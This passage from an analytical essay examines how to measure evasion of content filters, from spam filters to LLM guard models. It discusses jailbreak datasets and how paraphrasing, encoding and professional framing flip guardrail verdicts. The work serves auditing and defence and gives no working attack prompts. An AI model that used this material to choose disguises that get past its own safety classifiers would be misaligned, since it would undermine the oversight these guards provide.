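The Base64 result is unlikely to be explained entirely by SpamAssassin failing to read the encoded text, at least for standard Base64 encoding declared in a header. According to Apache SpamAssassin's notes for rule writers, the program decodes Base64 before it applies its text rules. Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin rules file* also includes a rule that looks for message text "disguised using base64 encoding".

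Some other feature of these emails may have lowered their scores. Suppose that 100 phishing emails come from a reputable mailing service and score 2 points each, and another 100 come from a suspicious server and score 6 each, whether or not they are encoded. The mailing service encodes 80 of its emails and the server encodes 20. The encoded emails then average 2.8 points and the others 5.2. Base64 appears to lower the score by 2.4 points, although it doesn't change any email's score. A regression could correct for this if it included the sender, but Dalmiere and colleagues studied only the body of the message.

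Language could also explain a link between Base64 and fewer rule matches. Accented letters often need encoding, and many of SpamAssassin's rules match English phrases. French phishing emails might therefore be more likely to use Base64 and, separately, to trigger fewer rules.

The bias could also run the other way. If phishers mainly encode the messages that filters would otherwise catch, encoded emails start with more suspicious content, and their lower average score understates the benefit of encoding. The regression can't show which bias is larger. The researchers say they found associations and did not prove cause. A paired test, which scores the same email with and without the encoding, would be better evidence.

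Similar doubts apply to invalid HTML. Dalmiere and colleagues think that SpamAssassin penalises malformed messages, and some of its rules do. But in Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*, the rules for unbalanced or surplus tags add less than one point each, while the gap in the study was 2.2 points. The 2025 rules may have been harsher. Phishers who write bad HTML may also be careless in other ways that the filter detects.

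The gap for text in an image may be small because two larger effects partly cancel out. Moving words into an image hides them from the text rules, which lowers the score, but the score file also assigns up to 2.8 points to a message that consists of images with little text. A filter with OCR, or one without the image rules, could easily produce a gap in the opposite direction.

### The missing legitimate mail

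The study contains no legitimate email to compare these figures with, so it cannot show whether 28.8% is an unusual share for invalid HTML.

SpamAssassin's developers have long made this comparison for their own rules. Apache SpamAssassin's *Hit Frequencies* describes a script that reports the share of spam and of legitimate mail that each rule matches. In its example, based on 2,614 spam and 3,703 legitimate messages, one rule matches 3.443% of the spam and 0.162% of the legitimate mail. The script divides the first share by the sum of the two, which gives 0.955. A result near 1 means the rule matches almost only spam, and 0.5 means it matches the same share of both and is useless.

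On this measure, invalid HTML would score 0.5 if it appeared in 28.8% of legitimate mail and 0.91 if it appeared in 3%. The ratio is calculated as if phishing and legitimate mail were equally common. Where phishing is rare, most messages that a rule matches could still be legitimate, even with a ratio of 0.91.

The comparison needs a large collection of mail that someone has sorted. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, about 15 volunteers classify roughly a million of their own emails by hand, and the project mostly trusts them to do it correctly. To extend the work of Dalmiere and colleagues, researchers could write an automatic rule for each technique and run the rules on a collection like this.

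A partial comparison already exists for hidden text. *Too salty to handle*, from Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, searched about a month of emails from the summer of 2025 for formatting that can make content invisible. This formatting was much more common in spam and other threats than in legitimate mail. But legitimate senders also used it, for example to include several layouts in one email so that the right one appears on a phone or a computer. Marketing emails also hide tiny images that record whether the recipient opened the message.

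The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size may not apply to ordinary mail. Cisco Talos searched emails that customers had reclassified, and legitimate messages in that group are probably odder than most. The search also counted formatting rather than hidden words, so a message with a harmless tracking image counts the same as one with a hidden page of text. The search covered only hidden text, which accounts for two of the ten techniques. A comparable figure for legitimate mail would be just as useful for the other eight.

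A researcher also needs scores for legitimate mail to interpret the score gaps, because without them it is unclear whether Base64 lowers the scores of all emails or only those of phishing emails. If it lowers both by two points, an administrator can restore the old error rates by lowering the threshold for encoded mail by two points. If it lowers only the phishing scores, they move closer to the legitimate ones, and any new threshold will let through more phishing or block more legitimate mail.

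### The same measurements on an AI classifier

To measure prevalence, an auditor would need real posts or prompts that people had labelled for both content and evasion technique. Dalmiere and colleagues could get phishing emails from a public reporting service, but the company that runs an AI model normally holds the prompts sent to it, so an outside auditor would depend on that company for access. Labelling would also be harder in some cases, because a person can see at once that an email asks for a bank password but may need to use the receiving model to find out what an encoded prompt asks for.

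Copies would be a problem here too. A user whose prompt is blocked can change a few words and try again, perhaps fifty times in an hour. If the auditor counts all fifty, one persistent user's attempts can look like a trend. The auditor could group these attempts by account identifier and time, but a company has more reason to withhold that data than any other.

The regression requires a score that the auditor can read, but some classifiers return only a verdict. A regression on verdicts is possible, but it needs more examples and can't detect a technique that moves an item from clearly disallowed to nearly allowed. OpenAI's moderation model returns a score for each category, so the auditor would have to decide in advance which category's score to use.

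A linear model is also poorly suited to scores between 0 and 1, because it could predict a score of −0.2 and it treats a fall from 0.98 to 0.95 as trivial. Analysts usually work instead with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the score. On that scale, a one-point drop takes a score of 0.98 to about 0.95 and a score of 0.50 to about 0.27. The same change in form can therefore look negligible for blatant content but decisive for a borderline case, so an auditor who tested only blatant examples might conclude that the classifier was robust.

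A gap would be harder to explain in a neural classifier than in SpamAssassin, whose rules and point values are public. Checking those rules shows that the obvious explanation for the Base64 result is doubtful. A neural classifier has no such list, and its score can also respond to text unrelated to the disallowed content. When Cisco Talos gave GPT-4o mini the full source of a phishing email, a little hidden text changed how the model interpreted the email's purpose. This was one example with one small model, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

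The benign comparison set would have to include content that uses the same forms for ordinary reasons. Programmers paste encoded data into prompts when debugging, memes are images with text, and standard Persian spelling uses an invisible character between some letters. Suppose that 2% of disallowed prompts and 1% of allowed ones contain encoded text, and that one prompt in a thousand is disallowed. In a million prompts, a rule that blocked all encoded text would stop 20 disallowed prompts and 9,990 allowed ones.

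## What samples of reported and collected evasions leave out

A phishing email appears in a study of reported mail only if the filter delivers it, the recipient notices something wrong and reports it, and an analyst confirms the report. The emails that meet all these conditions may not resemble those left out.

Suppose phishers send 1,000 emails with malformed markup and 1,000 with their text in an image. The filter misses 100 of the malformed emails and 300 of the image emails. Malformed emails often look odd, so employees report 60 of the 100 that got through, but only 30 of the 300 image emails. The reports would include twice as many malformed emails as image emails, although the filter missed three times as many image emails.

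This is selection bias, and collecting more reports would only give the same misleading ratio more precisely. The 386 reported emails that Dalmiere and colleagues studied include only those someone noticed. Betts and colleagues collected spam from decoy addresses, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing it. But no filter had screened that spam, so it is evidence of what spammers send, not of what gets past filters.

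### Phishing that got past five companies' filters

Boulila and colleagues studied emails that employees had found in their inboxes, so the emails had certainly got through the filters. The five companies work mainly in travel technology, and the largest has more than 20,000 staff. Employees report roughly 14,000 emails a month, and a security expert examines each one. On average, 61.3% of the reported emails are spam, 35.0% are legitimate and 3.7% are malicious. From January to October 2024, the experts confirmed 5,181 malicious emails, or about 518 a month.

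The researchers built an automated browser that opened the links in these emails as soon as an expert had confirmed them. It ran on a physical computer with a mobile connection, so that its visits would look like a person's. Only 1,551 of the emails (29.9%) led to an active phishing page with a fake login form. Nearly half contained no link or other web content. Most of those were attempts to start a conversation, for example about an invented overdue bill. Another 823 led to error pages. Some of those sites had probably closed, but others may have detected the automated browser and blocked it, so 1,551 is a minimum.

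In 1,137 of the 1,551 active phishing cases, the page imitated a login page belonging to one of the five companies. Boulila and colleagues offer two explanations for why so many cases were targeted. Attackers who study a company may write emails that evade its filters better, or employees may more easily recognise a fake of a page they use every day. Both could be true, and the reports can't show how much each contributes.

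The attacks also seem to have been small. The median phishing domain appeared in a single reported email. That could mean that few people reported it, so the researchers also checked Cisco's records of how often computers around the world look up each domain. These records are better evidence than the reports because they don't depend on employees reporting emails. Domains with one reported email had a median of only 43 lookups in the 30 days before the email arrived. There were exceptions, including one domain with more than 37 million lookups that appeared in only five reported emails. One attacker can also use many domains. *Behind the cloak*, Boulila's September 2026 thesis, concludes that reported emails of this targeted kind belong to broader campaigns that continue over long periods.

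The sample included phishing that other search methods would have missed. Some earlier security scanners had too little computing power to open every new website, so they opened only those with deceptive names, such as a misspelled brand. Only 82 of the 522 domains (15.7%) in the main group of phishing emails had such a name.

At least 270 emails had a long gap and then random text after the fraudulent request, which may have diluted the signs that filters look for. Another 35 contained faulty QR codes that phones could read but some filters could not. In April 2024, the researchers tested three leading email security products on such codes, and two missed the malicious link. The researchers told the vendors, and both products can now extract the link, so the test result doesn't show how they perform today.

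The added random text is harder to interpret. Boulila and colleagues say they can't determine which technique got an email through, because they can't see how the commercial filters work. They also had no blocked mail for comparison. If random text is more common in blocked mail than in delivered mail, it may not help phishers evade the filters.

### Why the counts give no miss rate

Calculating the miss rate takes two counts, the malicious emails that the filters missed and those they blocked:

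miss rate = missed / (missed + blocked)

The 518 phishing emails confirmed each month are only a minimum count of those the filters miss. The number of phishing emails blocked is unknown, because the roughly 10.2 million emails the filters remove each month (17% of 60 million) also include ordinary spam and presumably some legitimate mail.

The table shows how much the result depends on two guesses.

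| Malicious share of the blocked mail | Miss rate if employees report every miss | Miss rate if they report one miss in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 34% |

All six results are consistent with the published figures, and the highest is more than 600 times the lowest.

The companies could narrow this range by using the simulated phishing emails they already send to train employees. If employees reported 20% of the simulated emails, the 518 confirmed misses would suggest about 2,590 in all, assuming real phishing is about as easy to spot as simulated phishing. Experts could also label a random sample of the blocked mail to estimate how much of it is malicious. Neither step would require new technology, although a company might hesitate to publish the results.

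For the same reason, a change in the number of reports is hard to interpret. Experts at the companies confirmed an average of 885 phishing emails a month from March to December 2023, compared with 518 in the 2024 study period. The filters may have improved, phishers may have sent fewer emails, or employees may have grown tired of reporting them.

### Posts and images that researchers searched for

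Researchers who study social media often have no reports of evasion, so they collect posts and search them for it. They find only the evasions that their search method can detect.

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for pornographic advertisements that spammers had altered to get past image classifiers. They downloaded about 4.04 million images from two Chinese sites in 2018. Their tool kept images that contained text or a QR code, since an advertisement needs contact details, and then looked for explicit content around each person. They ran the remaining images through four widely used classifiers and counted only those that at least one classifier missed, which left 4,353 images.

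The collection is good evidence of what spammers really do. The researchers looked for the almost invisible changes that are the focus of most academic work on fooling image classifiers, and found none. The spammers' distortions were easy to see, but viewers could still tell what the picture showed.

The collection is much weaker evidence of how well the classifiers work. Each classifier detected between 28.5% and 39.7% of the images, but the researchers had already discarded every image that all four caught. If all four classifiers catch 600 of a site's 1,000 altered advertisements, only 400 remain in the sample. A classifier that catches 100 of those appears to have a detection rate of 25%, although it caught 70% of the original 1,000.

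*EVADE-Bench* has a similar problem. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built it from text and images on Chinese shopping sites, where sellers disguise banned claims about products such as weight-loss and height-growth treatments. They started with 25,380 texts and 48,000 images, removed duplicates and sampled for variety. They then ran several AI models on the rest and dropped every item on which all the models agreed, because they considered those items easy. Experts labelled the remaining 2,833 texts and 13,961 images. In the main test, the best model for text named at least one correct category for 54.6% of the texts.

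That figure describes hard cases, and accuracy on ordinary listings would probably be much higher. But models can agree and still be wrong. If a disguise fooled every model, they would all have called the listing harmless, and the researchers would have dropped it as easy. The benchmark may therefore lack both the simplest items and the most successful evasions. Confirming the correct categories was also difficult, since human experts who labelled the items independently named at least one of them only about 69% of the time.

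Another approach is to run a second detector and see what the first one missed. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) gave language models a few labelled examples of illegal advertising and applied this method to 200,000 texts from search engines and Twitter. Of the texts that the new method flagged and existing detectors did not, 61.8% were borderline or disguised advertisements. Most of the others were presumably false alarms.

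Auditors can also estimate how many disallowed posts two detectors both missed, using a method biologists developed to count animals. Suppose one detector finds 80 disallowed posts, another finds 60, and 48 posts are on both lists. The first detector found 48 of the second's 60, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all disallowed posts, there are 100 in total. Together the detectors found 92, so both missed eight. The calculation assumes the detectors make independent mistakes. Two classifiers that learned from similar text will probably miss the same disguises, in which case the true number of missed posts is higher than the estimate.

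### Prompts from forums and public chats

Collections of evasive prompts come mostly from people who chose to publish them. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that users had shared over about a year on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 as jailbreak prompts, meaning prompts written to get past an AI model's safeguards. They usually relied on the poster's tag or the forum's purpose. Three people checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks.

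The tags were reliable, and the collection gives a good picture of what circulated in public at that time. It leaves out prompts that people kept to themselves. It also can't show how often people used each prompt, because it counts one that a single person tried once the same as one that thousands copied.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to approximate real use. They write that traffic from AI companies would give the most accurate test, but that privacy restrictions rule this out. So they took archived vote counts from a website where users rated jailbreak prompts, and sampled prompts for each day in proportion to their votes. They added relabelled prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues, and ordinary requests from a public set of chatbot conversations. The resulting dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February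 to December 2023.

A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. This is good evidence that a fixed detector becomes less reliable as new jailbreaks spread. The size of the change is less certain, because votes on one website are a rough proxy for actual use. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. An attacker who changes their attempts in response to what the filter blocks could raise the miss rate much faster.

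Researchers who sample public conversations don't need anyone to have labeled a prompt as a jailbreak, but they do need another way to find the jailbreaks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public datasets with 2.2 million conversations and used automatic scores for toxic language. It counted a jailbreak as successful if both the user's text and the model's text scored above 0.5, and as failed if only the user's text did. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures.

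The rule errs in both directions. An insulting exchange can count as a successful jailbreak even if the user disguised nothing, while a well-disguised request may not read as toxic and so counts as a normal conversation. Creo and colleagues found that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, and they infer a practical limit on how sophisticated users' attempts become. That limit may hold for openly toxic chat, but the finding is weak evidence about evasion because the rule is most likely to misclassify the most elaborate disguises.

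In Shen and colleagues' forum collection, by contrast, jailbreak prompts were on average 1.5 times as long as other prompts. The samples may explain much of the difference between the findings. People publish reusable templates on forums, while a conversation dataset also contains short, crude attempts that nobody would bother to share.

### Who has a reason to report a miss

An employee who receives a phishing email didn't ask for it and could lose money or data. Reporting it takes a moment and may protect colleagues. A user who gets a disallowed answer they wanted from an AI model would gain nothing by reporting the classifier's miss, and might lose their account and a method that works.

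User feedback about an AI classifier is likely to overrepresent false alarms, because someone whose harmless question is blocked has a reason to complain, while someone whose harmful question is answered does not. An auditor who relied on complaints could easily conclude that the classifier was too strict, even if it missed most disallowed prompts.

The asymmetry also affects repairs. The vendors fixed their QR code scanners because employees reported strange emails and researchers followed up. If nobody had reported those emails, the weakness might have lasted much longer.

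Some people do publish jailbreaks, as the forums show, and a company can pay for reports. Cloudflare, an internet security company, rewarded Boulila and colleagues for showing that their automated browser could pass the company's test for bots. But payment attracts people who enjoy finding weaknesses, and their methods may differ from those of people who want to use the answers a jailbreak produces.

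Social media posts fall in between. A public post may reach people who dislike it and report it, but a post in a closed group of willing readers probably won't. For hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) includes a "proactive rate", the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. Suppose a platform has 1,000 disallowed posts. The classifier finds 95, users report five others, and 900 stay up unnoticed. The proactive rate is 95%, but the classifier has missed 905 posts, or 90.5%.

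### What companies can find in their own logs

AI companies that keep logs of prompts and answers largely don't need reports. They can draw a random sample of the prompts that their classifier allowed and have people check them. This sample can include misses that no user would report. Checking a sample of the blocked prompts as well would let a company estimate the missing denominator, which is the total number of prompts that should have been blocked.

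Companies have another advantage over email administrators because they also hold the response of the recipient, which is the model. A reviewer may not be able to read an encoded prompt, but if the model's answer is plainly disallowed, the reviewer can tell that the classifier missed it. A company can also run old logs through a newer, more capable model, which may detect disguises that the original classifier could not.

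Finding rare misses by random sampling takes a lot of reading. If one in 10,000 allowed prompts should have been blocked, reviewers have to read about a million randomly chosen allowed prompts to find 100 misses. If they read 3,000 and find none, the true share of misses among allowed prompts could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. For a service that allows 10 million prompts a day, that would be 10,000 misses a day.

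Reviewers can save effort by reading a larger share of the prompts that look suspicious and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. But the program that flags suspicious prompts often misses successful evasions. Companies may also delete logs early or promise customers not to read them, and a model that runs on a user's own computer sends no logs to its developer.

Automatic review can miss the same content as the classifier it checks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company is starting to use AI tools to help measure how common violating content is, and its next reports will reflect this. If those tools miss the same altered posts as the moderation system, the published figure will leave out the evasions an audit most needs to count.

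### What outsiders can check

Outsiders mostly see aggregate figures that the companies calculate. Meta estimates that its enforcement on Facebook was about 91% precise at the end of June 2026, so roughly nine in every 100 actions were mistakes. The false alarm rate, which divides the mistakes by all posts that the rules allow, would be far lower. Meta also says that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Prevalence measures what remains after moderation, so to work out a miss rate, an outsider would also need to know how much the company had removed, counted in the same way.

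Companies also publish threat reports about particular groups of attackers. These reports can show that someone used a technique, but the company chooses which cases to describe, so counting techniques across reports is a poor way to estimate how common they are.

The European Union requires more disclosure from platforms. Its Digital Services Act requires them to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. They must also send a public database a record of each moderation action that affects a user. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million of these records from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025.

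The records give the grounds for each action and how the platform carried it out, but they don't include the post itself, so an outsider can't relabel posts to check the platform's decisions or look for signs of evasion. A post that the classifier missed and nobody reported has no record, because the platform took no action on it, so a miss rate can't be calculated even from 630 million records.

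The records have gaps, too. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with the data from all eight platforms. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and the median delay between a decision and its record was 30.9 days on that platform. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days. A researcher who saw a sudden rise in removals would have to rule out a backlog before suspecting a new wave of evasion.

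To check a published error rate, an outsider needs a random sample of the underlying items that the classifier allowed and blocked, with their labels and the rules reviewers followed. The Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from the largest platforms, although Trujillo and colleagues report substantial barriers.

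## Testing the same content in a changed form

An auditor who can't get a sample of real evasions can test changed versions of known content instead. In a paired test, the auditor submits the same content to a filter in its original and changed forms, then compares the two verdicts. This requires access to the filter, but not user reports or company logs.

A paired test also rules out most of the alternative explanations that a regression can leave open. In the SpamAssassin regression by Dalmiere and colleagues, Base64-encoded emails scored lower than others, but they may also have had different senders, languages and subjects. In a paired test, both versions of a message have the same sender, language and subject, so these can't explain a difference in the verdicts.

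Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 100 disallowed prompts in plain form and 70 of 100 in a changed form. If these are two separate sets of prompts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Suppose instead that they are the same 100 prompts, and the classifier catches 12 only in plain form and 2 only in the changed form. If the form made no difference, those 14 prompts should split roughly evenly, and a split as lopsided as 12 to 2 would happen about one time in 80. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

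### What makes a pair valid

The original text and the changed version must mean the same thing. Morris and colleagues found with film reviews that automatic rewording can destroy the original meaning, and a classifier that passes a version damaged in this way has not made an error.

The filter must also have caught the original, because if it missed the plain version too, the change of form doesn't explain the miss. In the example above, the classifier missed the changed versions of 12 of the 80 prompts it had caught, so the evasion rate is 15%, although overall detection fell by only 10 percentage points.

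Selecting originals that the filter caught introduces its own bias. Some of them will have scored just above the threshold, and almost any change, even a meaningless one, will push a few below it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, control for this with a placebo. They studied guards that approve or block each action an AI agent proposes. They tested one version of the user's request that was reworded and another with only trivial spacing changes, then subtracted the verdict flips caused by spacing from those caused by rewording. In a second study, *ToolRosetta* (2026), they found that spacing changes alone flipped between 0% and about 5% of verdicts, depending on the guard and the test set.

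Finally, the tester needs pairs of harmless items, because a filter that blocks every encoded message will look perfectly robust if all the encoded messages in the test are disallowed.

### Rewording an answer

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guard models, which are classifiers that screen an AI model's prompts or answers. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. A small language model answered the prompts, wrote several paraphrases of each answer, and judged which paraphrases had kept the meaning. Each guard gave every version a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off.

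The main measure is the label flip rate, the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict. Among answers that a guard rated confidently unsafe (0.25 or below), the rate was between 36% and 75%, depending on the guard. Among confidently safe answers (0.75 or above), it was under 1% for all six guards.

This suggests that rewording produces misses far more often than false alarms, but the high figures are unreliable because the groups of confidently unsafe answers were probably small. Several of the percentages match simple fractions, such as 35.71% (5/14) and 75.00% (3/4).

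The language model also judged meaning poorly. On a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. Keeping only its most confident decisions raised this to 92%, but it then found fewer than 7% of the true matches. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and a guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised people in, so a different score may have been correct.

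A label flip rate also grows with the number of paraphrases. If each one has an independent 5% chance of flipping the verdict, the chance that at least one of n paraphrases does so is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each paraphrase has a 5% chance of flipping the guard's decision and the flips are independent, the chance of at least one flip is 5% for one paraphrase, 23% for five and 40% for ten. The same guard would look eight times worse in a study with ten paraphrases than in one with a single paraphrase. Real paraphrases of a text are not independent, because a borderline text may flip under most of them and a clear-cut one under none, so the rate usually grows more slowly than this. Testers should report how many paraphrases they tried and the average flip rate per paraphrase. The chance of at least one flip is still useful to know because some people make repeated attempts.

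Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score, by moving the scores in each set towards a target calculated for that set. When the target was the plain average, the scores drifted upwards, and the guards became more consistent partly by calling more answers safe. The researchers therefore used a more cautious target. For example, if a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, the target stayed near the lower scores of the majority.

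With this method, the average flip rate fell for all six guards. The smallest improvement was from 44.5% to 24.7%, and the largest was from 35.0% to 6.5%. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose by 1 to 3.3 points for five guards and barely changed for the sixth. The accuracy check is needed because a guard that labeled everything safe would also have a flip rate of zero.

The training carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and mock Shakespeare. Flips among confidently unsafe answers fell for every guard, but flips among confidently safe answers rose for three of the six, in one case from 18.9% to 26.9%. If the safe verdicts were correct, the additional flips are false alarms.

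*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) proposes that one cause of this instability is that guards treat explicit wording as harmful. They would then score a harmful request too low if its language is mild, and a harmless one too high if its language is blunt.

### Audits of commercial moderation services

Software engineers were running paired tests on commercial moderation services by 2023. *MTTM* (2023) studied 2,000 messages from real users, identified eleven kinds of change people make to toxic text, and applied them to other toxic texts. Across several commercial services and types of content, the highest error rate on the changed texts was 83.9%, so typical rates were lower.

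In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tried two milder kinds of rewording on four commercial services. Machine-translating one sentence of a comment into German and back changed few verdicts. Paraphrasing the comment with GPT-3.5 Turbo had a much larger effect. Three of the four services then rated as safe most of the comments they had previously rated unsafe. On a set of political comments from Reddit, one service flagged only 35% of those it had flagged originally.

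Achara and Chhabra read 100 paraphrases of harmful Reddit comments and judged that 16 were no longer harmful. In a second dataset, they judged 19 of 200 harmless. Suppose the 16% share from Reddit also applies to 100 comments that the service flagged, 65 of which lost their flag when paraphrased. Even if all 16 harmless paraphrases are among those 65, the service missed 49 of the 84 that were still harmful, or 58%, so harmless paraphrases would account for only some of the lost flags.

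Achara and Chhabra's summary measure of robustness has a different weakness. It compares the share of comments flagged before rewording with the share flagged afterwards. If 20 comments go from unsafe to safe and 20 others go from safe to unsafe, the measure is zero, although 40 verdicts have changed. They also publish the changes in each direction, which are more informative.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial services in 2024. One service missed 20.9% of the hateful texts in a dataset of mostly explicit abuse and 75.4% in a dataset of implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs. This doesn't establish that softer wording caused the difference, because the comparison isn't paired and the two datasets also differ in length and source. Much of the implicit dataset is machine-written, while people wrote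 the comments in the other.

The same audit does include a paired test for bias. Hartmann and colleagues took sentences that mentioned a minority group, replaced the group's name with that of a majority group, and compared the hate scores for 25,738 sentence pairs made from templates and 9,190 made from real posts. Most minority names raised the score. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

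This test works because the policy should treat the two sentences in such a pair alike. They don't mean the same thing, so it is not a test of evasion. An auditor could use it alongside a paraphrase test, since a classifier that reacts to the names of groups is likely to miss hateful posts that avoid those names and to flag harmless posts that use them. Hartmann and colleagues found both kinds of error in all five services.

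### Encoding and changes of notation

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied ten published techniques to each of 1,879 harmful prompts, producing 18,790 changed prompts. Detection fell from 81.6% to 57.5% for one guardrail and from 76.6% to 39.2% for another. On average, each technique made the first guardrail miss at least 24.1 of every 81.6 prompts it had originally caught, or about 30%. The true figure is higher if the guardrail also caught some changed prompts whose originals it had missed.

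Only three of the ten techniques encoded, enciphered or translated the prompt. On these three, the better guardrail caught 3% to 33% of the prompts. Yang and colleagues gave it a program that decodes or translates a prompt before the guardrail checks it, and trained the guardrail on a small sample of changed prompts. Detection on these techniques rose to 76% to 99%.

Across all ten techniques, decoding alone added 18.6 points to the detection rate and training alone added 34.0. The effect of training is harder to interpret. Every training example was a changed prompt labeled "unsafe", so the guardrail could have learned to block the form whatever the content. The 2,000 safe prompts used to measure false alarms were all in ordinary form, so blocking every encoded prompt would not have raised the measured false-alarm rate.

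In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts the same and changed the filter. Their guardrail caught 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts without a decoding step and all 100 with one. This is strong evidence that normalisation works when the developer knows which encoding to expect, but it doesn't show whether normalisation works on encodings the developer did not think of.

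The safest way to preserve meaning is a conversion that a program can reverse. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote actions that AI agents had proposed, such as booking a hotel, from a structured data format into a line of computer code or a typed command. A program then converted every rewritten action back and checked that it matched the original exactly, so no one had to judge whether the meaning had survived.

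When the actions were changed to typed commands, the large general-purpose models tested as guards were hardly affected, but the false alarm rates of four of the five specialised guards rose by 21 to 47 percentage points. One of these four blocked 196 of 868 harmless actions that it had previously allowed. Its false alarm rate rose by 21.2 percentage points (184 actions), so it must also have allowed about 12 that it had previously blocked.

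Three of the four specialised guards caught more harmful actions in the new form, and the fourth caught the same number. A tester who used only harmful actions would have concluded that the change did no damage. When the researchers converted the commands back before the guard examined them, the effect necessarily disappeared, because the guard then received its original input.

### New prompts are not changed prompts

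Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, some public and some new. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this.

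With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is small beside the 57-point gap. The larger problem is that Young wrote the new prompts for the study, mostly by placing a request in a professional setting, rather than rewording the public ones, and the two sets differ in subject as well as style. Some new prompts are also less clearly harmful. One illustrative prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information), which many policies would allow.

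The public set also has a larger share of harmless prompts, about 500 of 1,300, compared with only 10 of the 145 new prompts. (The rows in the study's table of sources add up to 1,545 prompts, but the reported accuracies fit 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts.) A guard that lets almost everything through will therefore have much higher accuracy on the public set, even if it is equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both.

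This seems to have happened with one of the other guards, whose accuracy fell from 51.1% on the public prompts to 24.8% on the new ones. Its published results imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its 26-point gap comes almost entirely from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the same calculation gives about 90% on the public prompts and between 29% and 36% on the new ones, so a large gap remains.

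A paired version of the study could narrow down the cause of the misses. The tester would put each public request into a professional setting and rewrite each new request in plain words. If the guard missed both public and new requests when they had a professional setting, the framing would be the cause. If it missed the new requests in both forms, the more likely explanations would be their content or the guard's prior exposure to the public set.

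When a test set contains both original and changed items, the proportion of each affects the overall scores. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a filter for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI model will read. It reports that the filter did better on changed records than on originals. The filter caught 97.0% of changed malicious records and 86.2% of original ones. It wrongly flagged 3.2% of harmless records inside an added wrapper of text and 19.9% of original harmless records. The overall figures of 94.8% caught and 11.7% false alarms are averages over these groups, so adding more changed records to the test would improve both without any change to the filter.

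### How the threshold can reverse a result

Ahmed and colleagues built a guardrail that estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful and normally blocks the prompt if the estimate is 0.25 or above. They tested it on 60 structured prompts, which place a harmful request in an innocent-looking setting. The guardrail caught none of them at its normal threshold and all 60 at a threshold of 0.03. A report could truthfully give either result, depending on the threshold used.

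The lower threshold should increase false alarms. Ahmed and colleagues' main results contradict their claim that it adds none, which they base on 2,000 harmless test prompts that all scored 0.027 or lower. At a threshold of 0.25, the guardrail caught 95.9% of 2,568 harmful prompts, or about 2,463, and 95.2% of everything it flagged was harmful. It must therefore have flagged about 124 harmless prompts, a false alarm rate of roughly 6%, and a lower threshold would flag at least as many.

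The scores for the structured prompts are also inconsistent. According to the paper, most were between 0.019 and 0.023, but a threshold of 0.03 would miss any prompt in that range. The reversal is a fair example of how a threshold can change results, but the drawbacks of the lower setting are unknown.

Ahmed and colleagues also suggest using the lower threshold only when a prompt shows signs of such a setting, such as a mention of research or education. This would reduce false alarms overall but concentrate the remaining ones on students and researchers. To find out how many people it would affect, a tester could put harmless questions into the same settings and score them at both thresholds.

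The threshold also affects how to read the commercial audits. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, the service that missed 75.4% of implicit hate wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts. It would score a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many more hateful texts, but it would also have wrongly flagged more harmless ones.

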